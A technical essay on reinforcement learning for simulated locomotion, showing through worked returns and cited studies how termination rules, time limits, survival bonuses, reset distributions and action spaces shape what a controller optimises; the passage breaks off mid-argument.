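# Termination Conditions, Reset Distributions and Action Spaces as Hidden Reward Design in Simulated Locomotion

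## What a designer fixes besides the reward

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts and receives a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the controller to increase the total reward it collects over time. Researchers use this method to make simulated bodies hop, walk and run in a physics engine, and robotics groups transfer some of the resulting controllers to real robots. Papers often report that a gait emerged from a simple reward, typically one for forward speed. *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (Heess, TB and colleagues, 2017) made the best-known claim of this kind, for bodies that learned to run, jump and crouch through obstacle courses.

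Besides the reward, a designer chooses when an attempt ends, what pose the body starts in, what the controller can sense, and how its outputs act on the joints. Any of these choices can encode a preference about how the body should move. When a paper credits a gait to a simple reward, how much of the designer's intent is in these other choices?

### The learning problem

A planar walker is a two-legged figure with six motorised joints that can move only in a vertical plane. Many times a second, its controller reads a list of numbers describing the body and outputs six numbers, one per joint. The rule that computes these outputs from the list is the *policy*, which is nearly always a neural network. An *episode* is one run of the simulation, from a starting pose until the simulator resets the body.

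Training tries to make the *return* large. The return is the sum of rewards from a given moment onwards, with later rewards shrunk by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes two roles for the discount factor γ. If γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, discounting keeps their sum finite even if the walker never stops. It also amounts to assuming that the episode has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at the next step. In *Learning to Locomote*, a study of how the design of locomotion tasks affects results, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) set γ to 0.99. At their 60 decisions a second, a reward 500 steps away is about eight seconds in the future, and it is weighted at less than 1% of its undiscounted value.

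The *value function* gives the expected return from each state of the walker under the current policy. It isn't known in advance, so many learning algorithms estimate it by adding the reward just received to their current estimate of the return that follows, which is called *bootstrapping*.

Theorists describe such a task as a *Markov decision process*. For the walker, this consists of the possible states (the position and velocity of every body part), the possible actions, the physics that leads from one state to the next, the reward function, and a distribution of starting states. If the policy sees only part of the state, the process is "partially observable" (a POMDP), and the description adds a set of observations and a rule for producing them. In *Gymnasium*, Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) matched this list against the functions in their widely used software library. They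 write that the one function left over, which decides whether a state ends the episode, "does not correspond to any element of the classical POMDP description", but they keep it for practical reasons.

Formally, a rule for ending episodes can be treated as part of the environment. A fall moves the walker into an *absorbing state*, which it never leaves and where the reward is always zero.

### Two ways for an episode to end

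*Termination* is an ending that the learner treats as final. *Truncation* is an ending for convenience, usually because time ran out, after which the walker could have gone on. The difference comes down to a single term in the arithmetic. When the learner updates its estimate for the last step of an episode, it aims at

- $r + \gamma V(s')$ if the episode was truncated, where $V(s')$ is the estimated value of the final state;
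- $r$ alone if the episode terminated.

Suppose the walker earns 1 per step and could continue indefinitely. With γ at 0.99, the value of continuing is 100. If a time limit ends the episode at step 1,000 and the learner treats this as truncation, the target for the last step is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. If the learner mistakes it for termination, it assumes no further reward and the target is 1. Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* calls this mistake common. Older versions of the Gym library reported both kinds of ending through one "done" signal, which learning code often used to decide whether to bootstrap. The library has reported them separately since version 0.26.

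Whether an episode terminates or truncates also affects the agent's behaviour. Towers and colleagues give the example of a racing car that must finish a set number of laps. If crossing the finish line terminates the episode, a car that would crash just past the line loses no reward. If crossing it only truncates the episode, the best policy drives as though the race continued, a little slower and more safely.

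The designer partly decides which events count as termination and which as truncation. Towers and colleagues define truncation by time, but the Farama Foundation also gives a robot leaving its bounds as a possible case, and it treats a time limit as termination when the limit is part of the task. In mjlab, a current robot-learning library, the designer sets a flag on each condition. The example on its documentation page, *Terminations*, marks the time limit as truncation and a tilt of more than 1.0 radian (57 degrees) as failure. An *early termination* is a rule, like this tilt limit, that ends an episode before the time limit when some condition holds.

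### Bodies, suites and typical settings

Five simulated bodies come up repeatedly. Hopper is a single leg with a torso on top, moving in a vertical plane. Walker2D is a two-legged version of Hopper. HalfCheetah, also planar, has a front leg and a back leg. Ant has four legs and moves in three dimensions, with eight motor actions according to EnvPool, which reimplements these tasks. Humanoid is a rough human figure with arms.

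Most researchers encounter simulated locomotion tasks in OpenAI's Gym or its maintained successor, Gymnasium, where they run on the MuJoCo physics engine. PyBullet has its own versions on the Bullet engine. *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) introduced a suite of tasks that also run on MuJoCo but follow different conventions. Isaac Gym and the later Isaac Lab simulate thousands of copies of a robot at once on graphics processors, and much current work on real legged robots starts in these simulators.

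The default settings for three of the bodies, from Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, *Half Cheetah* and *Humanoid* pages, show what a designer fills in.

| | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torques per action | 3 | 6 | 17 |
| Numbers observed | 11 | 17 | 348 |
| Time per action | 0.008 s | 0.05 s | 0.015 s |
| Random offset of starting position | up to 0.005 | up to 0.1 | up to 0.01 |
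| Early termination | torso at or below 0.7 m, tilt of 0.2 rad or more, or extreme state values | never | torso outside 1.0–2.0 m |
| Survival bonus per step | 1 | none | 5 |
| Time limit | 1,000 steps (8 s) | 1,000 steps (50 s) | 1,000 steps (15 s) |

The *survival bonus* is a constant reward for every step on which the body has not fallen. It is part of the reward, but it depends on the termination rule, because the same height and tilt limits define "fallen" for both. Each metre per second of forward speed adds 1 to Hopper's reward and 1.25 to Humanoid's. Humanoid's survival bonus is 5, so it earns as much for standing still as the speed term would give it at 4 metres per second.

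The *reset distribution* is the distribution from which the simulator draws each starting state. In these benchmarks it is usually narrow. Hopper starts upright, within half a centimetre of the same height, and PyBullet's bodies start with each joint angle within 0.1 radian of a default. The Control Suite, by contrast, starts its hopper in a random configuration. Tassa and colleagues never allow a single fixed starting state because they want to avoid solutions learned by rote.

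The *observation space* is the set of quantities the policy receives. In Hopper, these are the torso's height and angle, three joint angles, the velocities of all five, and the forward speed. By default, the observation space excludes the body's position along the track. The Farama Foundation says that leaving it out can serve as an *inductive bias*, a built-in preference for certain solutions, here for moving the same way wherever the body is.

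With actions there are two main conventions. In the Gymnasium tasks above, the policy outputs torques and the simulator applies them, within limits. The alternative is the *PD target*: the policy names a desired angle $\bar{q}$ for each joint, and a proportional-derivative controller works out the torque from the joint's actual angle $q$ and velocity $\dot{q}$,

$$\tau = -k_p (q - \bar{q}) - k_d \dot{q}.$$

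A PD controller behaves like a spring that pulls the joint towards a target, with a damper to stop it overshooting. The designer picks the stiffness $k_p$ and the damping $k_d$ by hand. The *action space* covers the quantities the policy outputs, their limits, and the rule that turns them into torque. The same output can have different effects in different action spaces. For example, a constant vector of PD targets can hold a pose, while a constant vector of torques keeps pushing the joints.

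The designer also sets the *control frequency*, which is how often the policy chooses an action. The simulator advances in small time steps and repeats each action for several of them. Hopper's default is four steps of 0.002 seconds, or 0.008 seconds per action. In their PD version, Reda and colleagues updated the physics 1,200 times a second, the PD controller 300 times and the policy 60 times. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* recommends between 0.01 and 0.1 seconds per action, so Hopper's default is slightly too short.

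Modern frameworks make it easy to see how many separate decisions a designer makes. *Isaac Lab* (2025) describes environments built from eight kinds of module: observations, actions, rewards, terminations, commands, curricula (schedules of rising difficulty), events such as resets, and recording. Zakka, Liao and colleagues (2026) adopt the same modular design in *mjlab*, but describe a humanoid robot's natural running gait as emerging from "this reward structure". They don't claim the reward is simple, since it has many terms, but the sentence doesn't mention the other modules. *A Walk in the Park* (2022), on a robot that learned to walk in 20 minutes, makes the more careful claim that a simple reward was enough *given* the chosen state and action spaces.

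### Optimum, search and score

A choice outside the reward can change the *optimum* (which behaviour has the highest expected return), the *search* (how easily a learner finds that behaviour), or the *score* (the number by which experimenters judge success). Only a change to the optimum is reward design in the strict sense. A reward function serves to rank behaviours, so a choice that reorders the ranking has the same effect as changing the reward.

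The Control Suite has examples of the other two, search and score. For search, one episode in ten of its robot arm task starts with the object already in the gripper or at the target, which Tassa and colleagues say is to help exploration. For score, the suite's tasks formally have no terminal states or time limit, but performance can't be measured over infinite time, so evaluation uses episodes of 1,000 steps with at most 1 point per step. *dm_control* (2020), a later description of the suite, adds that any score below 800 is confidently sub-optimal.

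Humanoid's height limits change the optimal policy. Without them, a humanoid that had fallen could keep earning the speed reward by crawling. Because the limits end the episode, a fall forfeits all future reward, including any from crawling.

That same rule also changes the search, because the learner no longer gathers experience of a body thrashing on the floor. It changes the score too, because rewards stop accumulating at the fall. If someone deletes a termination rule and the reported return drops, readers cannot tell from the drop alone whether a different behaviour became optimal, the old one became harder to find, or the return was counted differently.

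Choices of this sort are usually called *environment shaping*, by analogy with reward shaping, which adds extra reward terms to guide a learner. *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term in a narrow sense, to mean training in a world whose starting states or dynamics are more helpful than those of the test world. In one task, an agent learned to hunt in a grid world that included tame deer, which walked towards it, and was then tested in a world where all the deer ran away. Across the paper's five tasks, none of them locomotion, agents trained this way did better in the unmodified world than agents trained with shaped rewards.

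Co-Reyes and colleagues always tested in the original environment, so their shaping could change how an agent learned without changing the task or the score. Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024), in *Position*, extended "shaping" to cover every manual choice that makes training possible, including rewards, observations, actions and terminations. The broader definition suits locomotion better, but it loses that safeguard, because the standard benchmarks normally train and test a body under the same rules and have no separate original environment for testing.

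### Hidden specification or ordinary task description?

The headline "simple reward" arguably leaves out part of the specification, and Hopper's tilt limit is good evidence of this. A torso leaning 12 degrees has not fallen over, and a human sprinter leaves the blocks leaning much further. The limit rules out every gait that passes through such a lean, and a reader told only that the hopper earned reward for moving forward would not guess that the limit exists. Park and colleagues complain more generally that existing benchmarks "hide the true problem", because people have done the shaping before any algorithm runs.

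The opposing reading is that nothing is hidden. The Farama Foundation states the goal of Humanoid as walking forward as fast as possible without falling over, and ending the episode at a fall enforces the condition about falling. The settings are public, and every learner needs some starting state and some set of actions. Reda and colleagues, who study how much these choices matter, suggest treating many of them, including the survival bonus and the action space, as inductive bias. They point out that animals arguably benefit from something similar, since reflexes and the nerve circuits that generate rhythmic movement narrow the problem before learning starts.

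A limit of 1,000 steps is the same for Hopper, HalfCheetah and Humanoid and carries no information about how to walk, but setting the permitted height range involves a small decision about posture. The Farama Foundation advises designers to set this range according to the robot's height, and its example for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, allows the trunk to be between 0.48 and 0.68 metres high. Describing the task as "a reward for moving forward" leaves that decision out.

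## How ending an episode changes what is being optimised

When a body crosses a height or tilt limit, its rewards stop. This is the only way the limit affects the ranking of behaviours, so whether it discourages or encourages crossing, and how strongly, depends on the rewards the body would otherwise have collected.

### A state that pays nothing

The absorbing state makes this precise. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, use it to study imitation learning, where a controller learns from an expert's demonstrations. If the body enters the absorbing state after T steps, the return is

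$$G = \left(r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_{T-1}\right) + \left(\gamma^T \cdot 0 + \gamma^{T+1} \cdot 0 + \dots\right).$$

The second bracket is zero, so each behaviour has the same return in the endless process as in the finite episode. Resetting the body after a fall therefore poses the same optimisation problem as leaving it on the floor forever with zero reward.

Whether zero is a bad outcome depends on what the other states pay. Suppose every step pays a constant c, and the body falls after T steps. The return is

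$$c\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}.$$

With γ at 0.99 this gives the following returns.

| | Falls after 1 step | Falls after 50 steps | Never falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 per step, a fall ends the episode | 1 | 39.5 | 100 |
| −1 per step, a fall ends the episode | −1 | −39.5 | −100 |
| +1 per step, no termination | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| −1 per step, no termination | −100 | −100 | −100 |

When a fall ends the episode, the best behaviour at +1 per step is never to fall, and at −1 it is to fall on the first step. Without termination, a constant reward gives every behaviour the same return, so none is better than another. The preference for staying upright in the first row therefore comes from the termination rule and the sign of the reward together.

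*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for learning algorithms, includes a test based on the first two rows. The agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the episode. The reward for every step is +1 in one version and −1 in the other. An algorithm with a built-in bias towards ending early does well on the −1 version and badly on the +1 version, so a good score on one version alone may show only that the bias suited the task.

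Such biases arise easily when an algorithm learns the reward. In the methods that Kostrikov and colleagues examined, the reward comes from a classifier trained to distinguish the expert's moves from the learner's. One common formula for turning the classifier's output into a reward can never go negative, so it rewards the agent for staying out of the absorbing state whatever the classifier has learned. That suits a hopper but not a task where ending the episode means success, as a small example from the paper shows. An expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The learned reward is about 0.3 for the first move, 0.477 for the second, and close to zero for going back. The expert's return is 0.3 + 0.99 × 0.477, or about 0.77. An agent that goes back once before finishing collects the 0.3 twice and gets a higher return than the expert, about 1.06.

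A second formula is always negative and causes the opposite failure, because an agent trained with it cannot learn to value survival. A third can take either sign. Early in training, the classifier can easily distinguish the agent from the expert, so the rewards are mostly negative and agents often learn to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues remark that biases this strong can give good results even without demonstrations.

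Their remedy is to let the absorbing state have a learned reward of its own, $r_a$. The last step of an episode is then worth

$$r_T + \frac{\gamma\, r_a}{1-\gamma}.$$

At γ = 0.99, each unit of $r_a$ adds 99 to the value of ending. If $r_a$ is +1 in the first row of the table, all three returns become 100 and the preference for staying up disappears. Giving zero reward after a fall is therefore a choice about the objective, even though designers of standard benchmarks don't have to specify it explicitly.

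### What a fall costs

The same arithmetic gives the size of the penalty. A fall reduces the value of the current step from $r + \gamma V(s')$ to r alone, so it costs

$$\gamma V(s'),$$

the discounted value of the future that the body loses.

The return lost by falling grows as the policy improves. At +1 per step, a fall loses 99 for a policy that would otherwise never have fallen, but only 18 for a beginner that would have fallen 20 steps later anyway. If a skilled hopper earns 3 per step, from its survival bonus of 1 and a speed of 2 metres per second, it loses about 297. The discount factor matters just as much. At +1 per step, the policy that would never have fallen loses 19 with γ at 0.95 and 999 with γ at 0.999. Raising γ to make a learner give more weight to later rewards therefore also increases the loss from falling.

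A survival bonus can be rewritten as an explicit penalty for falling. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of +1 on each of T steps gives a return of $100 - 100\gamma^T$. The first term is the same for every behaviour, and the second is what a penalty of 99 on the step of the fall would subtract. Replacing the bonus with this penalty would therefore leave the ranking of behaviours unchanged. By this calculation, Hopper's bonus of 1 is equivalent to a fall penalty of 99, and Humanoid's bonus of 5 to one of 495. The beginner's loss of 18 is consistent with this, because it would have incurred the penalty of 99 in 20 steps anyway, and falling now only means that the penalty is discounted less.

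A fallen body usually moves slowly, so it would lose some speed reward even if the episode continued. Termination also removes the value the body could still have collected while on the floor. If the reward is for speed alone and the fallen body cannot move, that value is zero and termination does not change the optimum. If the body could crawl at half a metre per second, termination removes a further 49.5.

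The value of staying on the floor can also be negative, for instance when the reward includes a penalty for using torque. If each step brings a bonus of 1 and penalties of 1.5, the net reward is −0.5 per step, and the best policy ends the episode as soon as it can. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) describes early termination as a "double-edged sword" for this reason. It typically speeds up learning a great deal, but it can do harm when a reward's positive and negative terms are out of balance. The paper recommends a survival bonus or a penalty on the final step, and says that earlier work had not stressed the danger enough. In its pendulum example, termination without a bonus gave a cost-minimising optimiser more local optima to get stuck in, while termination with a bonus removed local optima.

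Even a large fall penalty may do little to determine *how* a robot moves. With a constant reward, a hopper that stands still for ever earns the same return of 100 as one that hops for ever. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, analyse this limit for robots that learn from a human supervisor's emergency stops. In one of their tasks, the supervisor stops a simulated lander whenever it descends too fast near the ground. A method that optimised only to avoid stops learned to stay away from the ground altogether.

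Pronovost and colleagues also analyse the opposite extreme, in which the supervisor stops the robot whenever its action differs from the expert's. Only the expert's own policy avoids every stop, so the stopping rule specifies the whole behaviour and no task reward is needed. Between these extremes, they measure how informative a rule is by how much the true task reward can vary among the policies that satisfy it. Hopper's limits are well towards the weak end because they permit standing, shuffling and many kinds of hopping, so the speed reward must determine which of these scores best.

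### Why adding a constant matters

In a task that never ends, adding a constant $c$ to every reward adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ to every return, so the optimum stays the same. In an episodic task, it adds $c(1-\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)$, which depends on the number of steps $T$ before the episode ends. Subtracting 2 from the rewards in the first row of the table produces the second row and reverses the preference.

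*Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte, 2025) proves a version without discounting, for episodes that are certain to end. The expected return equals the expected number of steps multiplied by the average reward per step. Adding a constant to the reward at each step therefore adds that constant times the expected episode length to the expected return.

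The same line of reward code can therefore determine what is optimal for one standard body and have no effect on another. HalfCheetah never terminates, so a survival bonus of 1 would not change its optimal policy, provided the learner handles the time limit correctly. In Hopper, the same bonus rewards time spent upright. Comparing only the two reward functions would not reveal this difference.

Designers often want to add reward terms that speed up learning without changing the optimum. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the classic recipe. The designer chooses a *potential* Φ, which is any function that scores states by how promising they look, and adds to each step the shaping reward

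$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

They proved that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and that any other kind of added term may change it unless one assumes more about the task.

The reason is that the terms cancel in pairs. Over T steps the shaping rewards sum to

$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The second term depends only on the starting state, which the policy does not control. In an endless task with a bounded potential, the first term goes to zero. If the episode terminates at step $T$, the first term remains in the return, and the policy influences when and where the episode ends. Suppose a designer gives upright states a potential of 50 and fallen states a potential of 30. A fall that ends the episode at step $T$ then adds $30\gamma^T$ to the return, so earlier falls add more.

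The potential of every terminal state must therefore be zero. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, credit this condition to earlier work by Grześ and use it to explain why adding a constant to the reward can change an episodic task. Adding a constant c at every step is equivalent to shaping with a potential of c/(γ − 1) in every state. To leave the task unchanged, that potential must drop to zero at the end, which makes the shaping reward on the final step c/(1 − γ). A designer who adds 1 per step at γ = 0.99 would therefore have to give a reward of 100 when the body falls, which exactly replaces the bonuses lost by falling. A survival bonus adds the constant without this final reward, so it favours policies that keep the body upright.

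Müller and Kudenko also ask for the potential to be zero where a time limit cuts an episode off. A learner that counts only the rewards up to the cutoff needs this, but one that bootstraps from the final state does not. Shaping lowers the bootstrapping learner's estimate of the remaining value by $\Phi(s_T)$, which cancels the leftover shaping term.

### Termination as a discount of zero

The absorbing state is a fiction added to the simulated world. White (2016), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, removes it by letting the discount vary. Each transition from s to s′ under action a has its own discount γ(s, a, s′), and the return multiplies together the discounts met along the way:

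$$G_t = r_{t} + \gamma_{t}\, r_{t+1} + \gamma_{t}\gamma_{t+1}\, r_{t+2} + \dots$$

An ordinary step might have a discount of 0.99. A transition that ends the episode has a discount of 0, so rewards earned after it don't count towards that attempt. The simulator can therefore move the body straight to its next starting pose.

In this formulation, Hopper's tilt limit sets the discount, which is 0.99 while the torso stays within 0.2 radian of upright and 0 once it leaves that range. White separates a problem into the dynamics of the environment and a task placed on top of them, and puts the discount function in the task, next to the reward. This supports counting termination as part of the objective, but not conclusively, because the absorbing-state version puts termination in the environment and gives the same returns. Under both descriptions, moving the limit can change which behaviour is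 best.

The discount has to depend on the whole transition. In White's example of three states in a row, moving right from the third ends the episode and returns the agent to the first. If the designer assigns the zero discount to the first state, moving back into it from the second also counts as an ending, and the learner misvalues that move. Hopper avoids this problem because its termination limits depend only on the pose the body reaches, and no starting pose violates them.

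Discounts between 0 and 1 act as a softer kind of ending. White tests this on a simulated taxi that receives a penalty of 1 per step and an extra penalty for turning, which doubles with a passenger aboard. With the pickup as a subgoal and a discount of 0 there, the taxi takes the route to the passenger with the smallest penalty, ends up facing the wrong way, and finishes the whole trip with a total of −8. A discount of 0.1 counts some of the later penalties and improves the total to −7.7. When White instead applies the zero discount to the state of being at the pickup point with a passenger, the taxi collects the passenger and keeps returning to that spot indefinitely. Each return cuts off future penalties, as in the −1 row of the table, so the policy never completes the delivery.

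A probability of ending has the same effect as a discount. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2022) models a human observer who may halt an agent, with a probability that rises as the agent's bad behaviour accumulates. After a halt, the agent receives no reward for the rest of the episode. The paper's practical algorithm estimates the chance of a halt and uses it to adjust the discount factor at each step.

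### What a survival bonus buys

Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, work out what objective a learner pursues when episodes can end by degrees. The designer sets a *continuation probability* α(s, a) between 0 and 1, which falls when the body breaks some limit. At each step an imaginary coin comes up heads with probability α, and the body "survives" as long as every coin so far has come up heads. Reward counts only while it survives. Averaging over the coins changes the learning problem in two places:

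$$r \to \alpha r, \qquad \gamma \to \gamma\alpha.$$

An α below 1 reduces both the current reward and the weight on all later rewards. With α equal to 0 beyond a limit and 1 inside it, this is ordinary early termination, except that the step that crosses the limit also loses its own reward. Values in between can still reduce the return sharply. A posture with α = 0.9 turns a reward of 1 into 0.9 and a discount of 0.99 into 0.891. Holding that posture forever gives a discounted return of about 8.3, compared with 100 for a posture with α = 1.

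The theorem concerns what happens when the designer adds a constant κ to the reward. It measures survival at a random moment, chosen so that step t has probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$, which is the weight that discounting gives to that step. If J(r) is the return under the modified reward and discount, then

$$(1-\gamma)\,J(r+\kappa) = (1-\gamma)\,J(r) + \kappa \cdot \Pr(\text{survival to the random moment}).$$

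The constant adds only κ times the probability of survival. The return is a sum of rewards, each weighted by the discount and by the chance of having survived so far, so the constant is multiplied by the sum of those weights. Multiplying that sum by 1 − γ gives the survival probability. In the worked example, a body that earns +1 for 50 steps and then falls has a return of 39.5. Multiplying this by 1 − γ gives 0.395, the chance that the random moment comes within its first 50 steps.

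Suppose a designer wants the best performance subject to a minimum probability of survival. The standard method weights the constraint by a Lagrange multiplier, and Milosevic and colleagues prove that this multiplier enters the problem as a constant added to every reward. A survival bonus is therefore the multiplier on a survival constraint, even if the designer picked it by trial and error. A designer can also add a survival bonus unintentionally. To minimise an effort f between 0 and 1, for example, they might use 1 − f to keep the reward positive, and the 1 contributes a full survival-probability term to the objective.

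The result assumes that rewards are bounded and non-negative, and that γ is below 1. It also assumes that the continuation probability depends only on the current state and action, and that the random moment is independent of both the body's motion and the coins. The identity holds for any bounded reward, but α has its intended meaning only when rewards are non-negative, because shrinking a negative reward would make a violation attractive. Tasks with signed rewards, including many locomotion tasks with torque penalties, need a large enough constant added to the reward before the interpretation applies.

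The survival probability is also an average over time, so it can be high even when a fall is certain. A body that always falls at step 500 has a survival probability of 0.993 when γ is 0.99, because discounting gives little weight to later steps. Because α depends only on the present step, it cannot express a budget such as "end the episode at the third stumble" unless the state includes a count of stumbles. Within those limits, the theorem justifies a practice that researchers had already used to impose constraints on legged robots.

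### Time limits mistaken for falls

A time limit ends an episode just as a fall does, and a learner that treats the two alike subtracts γV(s′), the discounted value of the next state, from its estimate of the return when time runs out. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) analysed this error and measured its effects in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*.

A learner that treats the time limit as a true termination receives contradictory targets for the same state. A hopper in mid-stride at step 400 looks exactly like one at step 1,000, because the observation contains no clock. With a reward of +1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, the first has a target near 100 and the second a target of 1, so the estimate settles on an average. For a body that looks the same at every step and never falls, a limit of T steps acts like a 1-in-T chance of dying at each step, which adds an unintended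 discount. The estimated value of surviving drops from 100 to about 91 with a limit of 1,000 steps, and to about 67 with a limit of 200.

The damage also grows as the policy improves, since a policy that rarely falls reaches the time limit more often. Pardo and colleagues saw this pattern with the PPO learning algorithm. On Walker2D and Humanoid, standard PPO at first kept pace with a version that could observe the remaining time, then levelled off. Without discounting, standard PPO often diverged drastically.

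How to remove the contradiction depends on why the time limit exists. If the task lasts a fixed time, the agent should observe how much time is left. If the limit is only a convenience for training, the learner should bootstrap at the cut-off, which Pardo and colleagues call *partial-episode bootstrapping*.

In a small grid world, the choice alters behaviour even though the grid and reward function stay the same. Reaching one corner gives a reward of 50, reaching the opposite corner gives 20, each move carries a penalty of 1, and an episode lasts three steps. The standard learner heads for the nearest goal even when it lacks the time to get there. The learner with a clock does so only when it can arrive in time, and otherwise stays put to avoid the penalty. The learner that bootstraps always heads for the 50.

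In Hopper, an agent with 300-step episodes and a clock in its observations learned to hop forward efficiently, then throw itself forward just before time ran out. This gained extra distance, and the episode ended before the agent could lose reward by falling. Pardo and colleagues compare this to a photo finish. The policy works well for maximising return over 300 steps but is useless for travelling any further. An agent trained without a clock or discounting instead stayed in place and collected the survival bonus.

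With bootstrapping at the cut-off, a hopper trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, more than two hours of simulated time. In a comparison on Hopper and Walker2D, agents trained on 300-step episodes and then ran for up to a million steps in testing. The bootstrapping agents clearly outperformed standard PPO, including standard PPO trained on the default 1,000-step episodes. Results were similar on a task of pushing a cube to a series of targets, with 50-step episodes in training and 1,000-step episodes in testing. All these tests reward indefinite operation, the goal that bootstrapping assumes, so they show the harm of training for the wrong horizon more than any general superiority of the method.

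The error can also distort conclusions about learning algorithms. Earlier researchers had found that agents performed worse when they stored too much past experience for reuse. Pardo and colleagues reproduced the finding in a grid world with a 200-step limit, then corrected the target at the limit. Learning became much faster, and the amount of stored experience made almost no difference.

Bootstrapping depends on a sensible value estimate for the state where the episode was cut. Pardo and colleagues recommend varied starting states so that the learner gathers experience of such states. The same concern applies if a designer marks a tilt limit as truncation. In principle this removes the fall penalty, since the learner now counts the value of continuing. But if every episode stops at the limit, the learner gets no experience beyond it, and the value it uses there is extrapolated by the neural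 network.

Reda and colleagues later confirmed that bootstrapping at time limits helps, most clearly on Ant and HalfCheetah, which reach the limit more readily. They note that this detail is "often overlooked or left undocumented". If a paper doesn't report whether the learner bootstrapped at time limits, readers can't tell from the published reward and termination rule alone which objective it was optimising.

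## How starting states, observations and action limits steer learning

Ending an episode early removes later rewards from the return. Starting states, observations and actions can also change which behaviour is best, without changing the reward formula at each step. The reset distribution sets which situations count towards the average return, the action space limits how the body can move, and the observation space limits what the policy can react to.

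### Averaging over starting states

A policy π has a different expected return $V^\pi(s)$ from each starting state s. Training maximises the average

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s_0 \sim \rho}\left[V^\pi(s_0)\right] = \sum_s \rho(s)\, V^\pi(s),$$

where ρ is the reset distribution. Changing ρ changes the weights in this sum, so one might expect it to change the best policy too.

If a policy can observe the full state and pair any state with any action, one policy is optimal for every distribution of starting states. This follows from a theorem of Bellman and Dreyfus (1959), which shows that a single policy achieves the highest possible value from every state. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) uses the theorem throughout its analysis. The starting state doesn't affect the optimal policy because the best action in a state depends only on what can follow.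 For example, if the best possible return is 100 from standing and 60 from lying on the floor, a single policy achieves both. Its average return is 100 when every episode starts upright and 80 when half of them start on the floor, but it is optimal in both cases.

A narrow reset distribution leaves some behaviour undetermined. If every episode starts upright and the policy never falls, its return doesn't depend on what it would do on the floor. Two policies can therefore both be optimal even if only one of them could get up after a fall.

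### When the weights change the best policy

A small network may be unable to represent the best action in every state. Suppose it can learn only one of two gaits. The fast gait returns 100 from standing and 10 from the floor, and the cautious gait returns 80 and 60. If 20% of episodes start on the floor, the fast gait has the higher average return, 82 to 76. If 40% do, the cautious gait has the higher average, 72 to 64. The reward function is the same in both cases, so the designer's choice of starting poses determines how much speed is worth giving up for the ability to recover. Kakade and Langford (2002) warn in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* that, within a restricted class, the best policy for a convenient training distribution may do badly from the starting states that matter.

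Missing information has a similar effect. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, construct a task with two states that look identical to the policy. Action A earns a reward in the first state and moves to the second, where it incurs an equal penalty and stays put. Action B earns the reward in the second state and moves to the first, where it incurs the penalty and stays put. With rewards of ±1 and a discount factor γ of 0.99, a policy that can tell the states apart earns 100. Always choosing A returns −98 from the first state and −100 from the second, while always choosing B returns −100 and −98, so the reset distribution determines which of these two policies is better. Choosing between A and B with equal probability at each step is better than either, with an average return of 0, and a policy with enough memory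 to alternate them gets at least 98.

A walker faces the same problem if the simulator sets the floor's friction at each reset and the policy cannot sense it. The policy has to use the same gait on ice and concrete, at least until it slips, and the share of icy episodes determines how cautious that gait should be.

### A chain with a distant goal

Even where the optimum is fixed, the starting states can determine whether a learner finds it. Kakade and Langford illustrate this with a row of n positions and a goal at the right-hand end. In each position, two of the three available actions move the agent left and one moves it right. An agent that starts at the left and acts at random needs on average

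$$3\,(2^n - n - 1)$$

steps to reach the goal. That is 3,039 steps for 10 positions and more than $10^{15}$ for 50. At 60 decisions a second, the longer chain would take about 1.8 million years. Until the agent reaches the goal, it sees no reward and has nothing to learn from.

Now suppose the designer starts the agent one position from the goal and resets it after a wrong move. One attempt in three succeeds. Once the agent has learned that move, the designer starts it two positions away, where it needs one lucky move before the learned one takes it to the goal. If a single success is enough to learn each move, working back along the whole chain takes an average of 63 steps for 10 positions and 1,323 for 50. These resets change only the search, since the best policy is still "always move right".

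Policy Search by Dynamic Programming, an established algorithm, follows the same logic. It learns the last decision of an episode first and works backwards, using resets to reach each stage (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025, *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*).

More precise measurements would not help the learner that starts at the far end. Agarwal and colleagues analyse a similar chain with H + 2 positions for *policy gradient* methods, which adjust a policy in the direction that most increases its return. If the policy picks the right action less than a quarter of the time at every position, then for long chains even the exact gradient is no larger than $(1/3)^{H/4}$. With 602 positions this is below $10^{-71}$, although the policy is far from optimal. Algorithms that explore systematically can solve such chains in reasonable time. The difficulty affects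 methods that rely on random actions to find a reward, including the standard algorithms for locomotion.

### The mismatch term

Kakade and Langford let the designer train from a *restart distribution* μ that differs from the starts ρ on which the policy will finally be judged. Agarwal and colleagues give a version of their guarantee:

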